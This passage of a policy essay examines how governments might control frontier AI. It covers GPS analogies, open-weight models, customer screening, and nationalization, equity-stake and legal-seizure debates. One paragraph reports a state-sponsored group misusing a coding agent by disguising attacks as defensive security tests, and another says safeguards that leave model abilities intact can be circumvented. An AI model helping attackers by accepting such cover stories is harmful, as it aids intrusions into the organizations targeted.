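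Belfield's argument also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. He acknowledges that better algorithms, or ways to spread training across many sites, would weaken his argument. Grogan thinks this has already happened. His evidence includes DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost less than $6 million to train, and GPT-5, which needed less initial training than the model before it. These examples show that spending on initial training is a poor guide to a model's ability. But developers can also use computing power for later training and for letting a model reason longer, and the leading companies are buying more of it every year, so the examples don't show that it has stopped mattering.

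Galileo is also a limited precedent because keeping up with the best AI models is so expensive. European governments had to match a GPS signal that changed slowly, and their satellites stayed useful for years. A country that matched today's best AI model would soon fall behind again unless it kept spending. The European Union plans four or five large AI data centres, each with about 100,000 mostly imported chips. A single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000. Allies may want their own frontier models as much as they wanted their own satellites, but very few can afford them.

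Open-weight models offer these countries a cheaper way to protect their access to AI. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of the weights and enough computing power to run them, because neither Washington nor Beijing could then switch the models off. This would not guarantee access to newer models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

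### Can customer checks replace regional jamming?

Regional jamming works on every receiver in an area, whoever owns it. But customer checks depend on knowing who a user is and what they want, and a determined user can lie about both. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack roughly 30 organizations by disguising the work as defensive security tests. Monitoring helped Anthropic detect the campaign, but only after the group had broken into a few of its targets.

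Targeted denial also works only while the provider controls access to the model, which it can't do once a customer has downloaded it. Porteous and Kaplan's proposal therefore makes most sense for closed models that are clearly ahead of anything a refused customer could download. Once an open model catches up, refusing service achieves little, just as jamming only GPS does little against an enemy who can use BeiDou.

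Porteous and Kaplan make another comparison that may be more useful to safeguard designers. They liken safeguards such as Fable 5's, which leave the underlying model's abilities intact, to Selective Availability, which engineers learned to correct. The encrypted military GPS code was much harder to get around. If the comparison holds, such safeguards will need constant repair, and withholding a dangerous model from the public will be more reliable until someone else publishes an equivalent.

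### No single switch, and a state that needs the product

The US government built GPS and owned the satellites, so one presidential decision could change the signal for the whole world. Private companies develop and run frontier AI. Porteous and Kaplan count only a few laboratories competing for first place but more than a dozen not far behind. An order to one company leaves the others free to serve its customers, and an agreement with all the American companies would not cover Chinese ones. AI also changes almost monthly, whereas GPS stayed much the same for over a decade while officials studied what to do about it.

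The government depends on the AI companies it is trying to control, because agencies buy their most capable models from companies that also serve the public. American forces were using tens of thousands of civilian GPS receivers by 1994, but they also had their own military signal. Being a customer gives the government influence over AI companies, as it did with satellite images, but an order that harms a supplier may also harm the government's own work.

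Grogan sees open weights as a way for governments to stop depending on an AI company's policies or finances, because they would hold the model's weights themselves. The problem for the United States is that the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the House committee concluded that American developers offer no alternative at the price and performance customers want.

AI also depends on commercial revenue in a way that GPS did not. Taxpayers paid for GPS, so degrading the civilian signal never threatened the satellites' funding. AI companies pay for their next models with borrowed money, investment and sales, and a growing share of those sales comes from abroad. A long ban on foreign customers could leave an American company with less to spend on computing, which would shrink the lead the ban was meant to protect.

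## Whether governments will take ownership of frontier AI companies

A government that depends on private AI companies could try to buy or seize them. President Trump said in an interview published on 1 October 2026 that he would not nationalize the leading American ones, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Asked why the government did not take shares in them instead, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

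People who argue about nationalization often confuse whether governments will take over AI companies with whether they should. Someone can expect a takeover without wanting one.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

The best-known forecast of a state takeover is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. He thought such systems would decide the military balance, that a start-up could not protect them from Chinese spies, and that officials would not leave them in private hands once they understood this. He thought companies might join the project more or less voluntarily, much as Lockheed Martin builds aircraft for the Pentagon, so the government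 would not have to seize them. Aschenbrenner also thought a government project was necessary, so his essay is partly a recommendation.

That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a top priority rating for their supplies, but these measures would leave the companies in private hands.

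Two years later, private companies still develop the leading American models. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project. It is a programme for using AI in science, built around government laboratories, and does not take over the frontier companies. Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed, and he was right that officials would come to treat frontier AI as a security matter. So far they have acted through licences, contracts and requests.

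The best argument for a central project is that competition makes companies careless. A company that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, while a single national project could pause without losing to a domestic rival. One site would also be easier to guard than several. But a government racing against China might cut corners for the same reason a company does.

Rival governments might also attack such a project. According to a theory called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence, a state that aggressively seeks sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, perhaps with covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. A central project would give them one obvious target and a clear sign of US intentions.

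This is a good reason not to announce a race for dominance but a weaker reason to keep the companies private, because a rival that feared an American superintelligence would have much the same motive to sabotage a privately owned data centre. Measures short of government ownership can alarm rivals too. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the placement of Anthropic engineers inside the NSA, as proof that Washington will put its security demands above a company's values.

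### Public ownership: Ackerman for, Thierer against

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) makes a left-wing case for seizure. He starts from what people in the industry say about their own product. A senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman argues that if such people are sincere, a few executives are taking an enormous risk with everyone else's lives, and if they are exaggerating to attract investors, they are committing fraud. Either way, he thinks they should not be in charge.

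Some readers took Ackerman's column as a call to bail out the companies, and one told him how much France had paid for the firms it nationalized in the 1980s. In response, Ackerman (2026) clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he wanted the owners to get nothing and thought the government could use the Defense Production Act to take their companies.

His argument is strongest on accountability, because voters can remove a president but not the head of OpenAI. The weakest part is how the government would take ownership, since the Constitution requires compensation and the Act's power to seize property expired decades ago. He also objects that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, but seizure could give that state the models. Anyone who favours public ownership has to explain which public body would run the company and who could overrule it.

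Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any state ownership of AI companies. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes and profit-sharing "soft" nationalization, though "soft" usually covers more than that. He thinks both rest on the mistaken premise that AI is too important to leave to markets. He argues that officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, whereas in a market, many firms find out what works by trying things, and some fail. He would address AI's problems through broad taxes or general regulation.

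GPS partly supports Thierer's argument. Private companies built receivers far faster than the military could buy them, but the receivers depended on government-owned satellites. The state can therefore own one layer of a technology while companies compete fiercely in the others. By Thierer's reasoning, merging every frontier laboratory into one would do much more damage than buying a single company. His argument also works best for products whose failures are tolerable, and supporters of state control think a failure of frontier AI might not be.

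### Why soft nationalization is easier

The government can pursue many of its aims with tools narrower than ownership, whether it wants assured access for the military, a way to keep technology from China, or a veto over a dangerous release. Ownership would also be very awkward. Google has built its AI laboratory into the rest of its business, so the state would have to separate the two or take over far more than a laboratory. Many American politicians also credit private competition for the country's lead in AI.

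The government has a long list of possible levers, and by December 2026 it had tried or discussed most of them:

| Lever | What the United States has done |
|---|---|
| Oversight | Required reports from 2023 to January 2025; voluntary testing since 2024, with a formal early-access scheme added in June 2026 |
| Direct management | Nothing |
| Joint work | Models on classified systems; Anthropic engineers inside the NSA |
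| Limits on research | AI-powered cryptography work paused at the NSA's request |
| Limits on customers | The licence requirement for Anthropic's models, withdrawn after 18 days |
| Limits on release | A small first release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request |
| Limits on computing power | Controls on chip exports, but none on training at home |
| Staff and secrecy rules | Security clearances proposed for sensitive cryptography work |
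| Shares or profits | Possible stakes, discussed since June 2026 |

People who expect full nationalization can reply that practical obstacles matter only while officials are moderately worried. A government that believed a company was about to build something capable of destroying the country would probably find the money and votes to take it over. That seems right, but officials would still be likely to try weaker tools first, because their alarm will usually grow over months or years. The forecast of soft nationalization, meanwhile, includes so many of the possibilities between ordinary regulation and seizure that hardly anything could prove it wrong.

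The Cairo Review is more specific. It expects the United States to escalate in three stages:

1. **Visibility.** Companies report on their models and computing clusters and let officials test them.
2. **Conditional permission.** Officials gain a say over risky releases, who may use the models, and publication of the weights.
3. **Operational integration.** Companies build classified versions, depend on defence contracts and give the government priority in a crisis.

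It names four events that could speed this up: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. It predicts hard nationalization only if the stages fail to satisfy the government or a crisis intervenes.

Events have only partly followed this order. By early 2026 frontier models were already running on classified systems, a third-stage development, although the government had revoked its only reporting requirement a year earlier. The June directive imposed a licence requirement that lasted less than three weeks. The stages are more useful as a list of kinds of control, which can come in any order and be undone.

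According to the essay, cloud companies may also gain influence over releases. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, and Amazon's warning about Fable 5 set off the June directive. Future release decisions could therefore involve the laboratory, the government and the company that owns the data centres.

### Proposals for the government to own shares

In the first week of June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public a 50% stake in each of the top AI companies through a one-time tax paid in stock (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been promoting a milder version of public ownership to the administration for about a year, and people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%.

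On 5 June, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Some of the companies had not expected this (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*).

OpenAI made the most concrete offer when it discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to a Financial Times report summarized in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) quotes an estimate that the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, based on a valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House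 Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Trump's "I might" at the start of October suggests he still had no settled plan.

Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found that no legal mechanism existed for the government to take such a stake. The usual precedent is Intel, where the government agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10%. But Intel was already due federal grants, and officials used that money to buy the shares. AI companies are not due comparable grants, so they would have to give or sell the shares to the government, or Congress would have to pass something like Sanders's tax.

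Supporters argue that the public should share in the enormous wealth AI may create, particularly if many people lose their jobs to it. Techdirt's Mike Masnick sees the proposals as a president demanding a share in return for leaving companies alone, and asks who would bear the loss if AI shares fell.

A stake would also change the government's incentives as a regulator. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI at its March value would lose about $4.3 billion on paper if it blocked a model and the shares fell by a tenth. It might also be tempted to favor OpenAI over a competitor in which it owned nothing.

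The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it brings:

| Holding | Size | Say over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| US government in Intel, 2025 | About 10% | No board seat; votes with the board on most matters |
| US government in US Steel, 2025 | One "golden share" | The president can veto moving the headquarters or some plant closures |
| US government in General Motors, 2009 | About 61% | Forced out the chief executive as a condition of loans, then left daily decisions to managers |
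| Chinese state-backed fund in ByteDance's main Beijing unit, 2021 | 1% | Appoints one of three directors |

An arrangement like US Steel's would matter far more to an AI company than one like Intel's. A government share with a veto over model releases would amount to soft nationalization even if it paid no dividend, while a 5% stake on Intel's terms would mainly be an investment.

### "Potential nationalization" in the Senate

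The word "nationalization" has also appeared in draft legislation. In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and prepare options for overseeing them, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The department would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent system to Congress, according to the text on congress.wiki.

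Senator Marsha Blackburn's much larger draft AI bill, released in March 2026, would incorporate Hawley's bill, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). The Cairo Review quotes the same phrase from her draft.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* called the clause perhaps the most controversial in Hawley's bill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objected to Blackburn's version, accurately describing it as an order to study the nationalization of AI laboratories. Neither version would authorize anyone to seize a company. A completed study could still matter in a crisis, because frightened legislators tend to turn to whatever plan already exists.

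### What American law allows

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts usually set compensation at market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. At $852 billion, OpenAI alone would cost about as much as the Defense Department's budget for 2025. The government could wait for the price to fall, but if its own threats had caused the drop, the owners would surely ask a court for the earlier value.

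The U.S. government might still owe compensation if it took only the model. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. A developer forced to hand over its weights would have a strong claim that they qualify as such property.

The US government has often seized private businesses in wartime, usually temporarily. President Wilson took control of most of the railways in December 1917 under a 1916 law. A 1918 law guaranteed the owners an income based on their recent earnings, and the government returned the railways to them in March 1920.

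During the Second World War the US government seized coal mines, factories and other businesses, mostly to end labour disputes that threatened production. In April 1944 soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office. The government could owe compensation even when its control was temporary. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made it pay for a loss it had caused while running a mine.

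The main limit on presidents comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and on 8 April President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized the seizure, so he relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the order amounted to making law, which only Congress may do.

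Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become more influential. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in 1947.

A president who seized an AI company without a statute would face the same problem. A section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force, might help. It lets the president place compulsory orders for military goods and take over the plant of a company that refuses to fill them, but it covers only articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. A chatbot sold to the public does not fit that description well, though a custom military model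 might fit it better.

*Youngstown* does not stop Congress from authorizing a seizure and paying for it. The ruling may also protect an AI company less than it protected the steel makers. A court can return a steel mill largely intact. But if a ruling again took eight weeks and officials copied a model's weights in that time, the company could get its offices back and still have lost control of its main asset.

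### Would a seized laboratory still be worth having?

The most practical objection to seizure is that the researchers who make a laboratory valuable can quit. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former frontier laboratory employee who writes as jhallard, makes this argument. Researchers rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't fully write down, such as why one training run worked and another failed. Many are rich enough to leave, and California employers can't bind them with non-compete agreements.

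He imagines how coercion might go wrong:

1. The government forces a company to supply its current model, which falls behind the best within about three months.
2. It then demands a version without certain refusals, which the company has to train specially.
3. Staff work more slowly, and a few important researchers leave.
4. Investors worry about further demands, so the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy.
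5. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats and stricter security rules, which slow it down further.

By the end, the government controls a company that has fallen behind.

His best evidence is Meta, which hired researchers from its rivals for enormous sums and still had not caught up when he wrote in early 2026. This suggests that hiring good researchers is not enough to make a good team. But xAI, founded in 2023, was close enough to the frontier that he listed it as a possible member of the leading group. Chinese developers have also come within months of the frontier without employing the leading American teams, although some of them may have learned from American models. So the knowledge spreads, even if a government might not be able to reassemble it by force.

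Anthropic survived both the Pentagon dispute and the June directive in 2026, and published major cryptography results that November. But the government never forced it to retrain a model, which is when jhallard expects people to start leaving, so his prediction remains largely untested.

The usual reply is that the state needs only decision rights, such as a say over who may use a model and when the company may release it. Whether those rights are enough depends on what the government wants. Stopping something takes little cooperation, as the June directive showed. Getting a company to make something new takes much more, and the Pentagon could not even get Anthropic to drop two restrictions on its existing models. A government that mainly fears dangerous releases needs little from the company's staff, but one that wants the world's best military AI needs them to keep working hard.

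The staff may also matter less over time. Jhallard points out that every leading laboratory is trying to automate its own research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but if 15 executives ran it with mostly automated research, it would be more like an ordinary defence contractor. The government could then get what it wanted by waiting. But nobody knows how far automation will go, and the remaining researchers could gain bargaining power if they became even harder to replace.

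### Why China has less need to own its AI companies

Beijing has the power to nationalize its AI companies quickly, but an essay in the Cairo Review argues that it has less reason to do so because it can already influence them through what the essay calls "state steering". Officials can guide companies through Communist Party channels, cybersecurity reviews, compulsory registration of models, government purchases and access to computing power. State-owned companies can also build large data centres and draw private firms into national projects.

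China's leaders also want what private companies do well. Their AI plans depend on young researchers, competition among cities and firms, and customers abroad. A takeover could drive away the best people and make the rest answer to officials instead of users. The tacit-knowledge objection therefore applies in China too, even though its government faces much weaker legal limits.

The Cairo Review expects Beijing to take harsher measures if a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, a model caused a serious safety or political incident, or a war or acute crisis broke out over Taiwan. Beijing might also act if the United States crossed a dangerous threshold first, or if Chinese companies moved too much of their computing beyond its reach. Even then, it would probably start with tighter licences, compulsory access and direct instructions.

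Under China's approach, officials can intervene at every step, and they may do so too often and slow down the companies they want to help.

### What the earlier cases can add

The US government did not seize a successful technology company in any of the four main cases, so they provide no evidence of what happens when a state does. It built GPS itself. With encryption research, encryption exports and satellite images, it relied on grants, standards, licences, contracts and requests. Atomic energy is the closest case, but the state owned the fissile material from the beginning and only later let companies into the industry.

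The absence of seizures is still some evidence that officials usually found less drastic ways to get what they wanted. The encryption case weakens that evidence, because officials failed to stop publication of research and eventually gave up most of their export limits, yet still did not try to take over the companies or universities involved. But they had less reason to go further, since no encryption company was as important to the armed forces as a frontier AI company may become.

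In recent decades, the US government has taken large stakes in major companies mostly to rescue them. It took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in 2008 and most of General Motors in 2009, with the companies' agreement and when their shares were worth very little. It later sold both holdings. AI companies have promised to buy huge amounts of computing power and need growing sales or new investment to pay for it. If that money ran out, the government might end up owning much of a frontier AI company for much less than $852 billion, even under a president who had ruled out nationalization.
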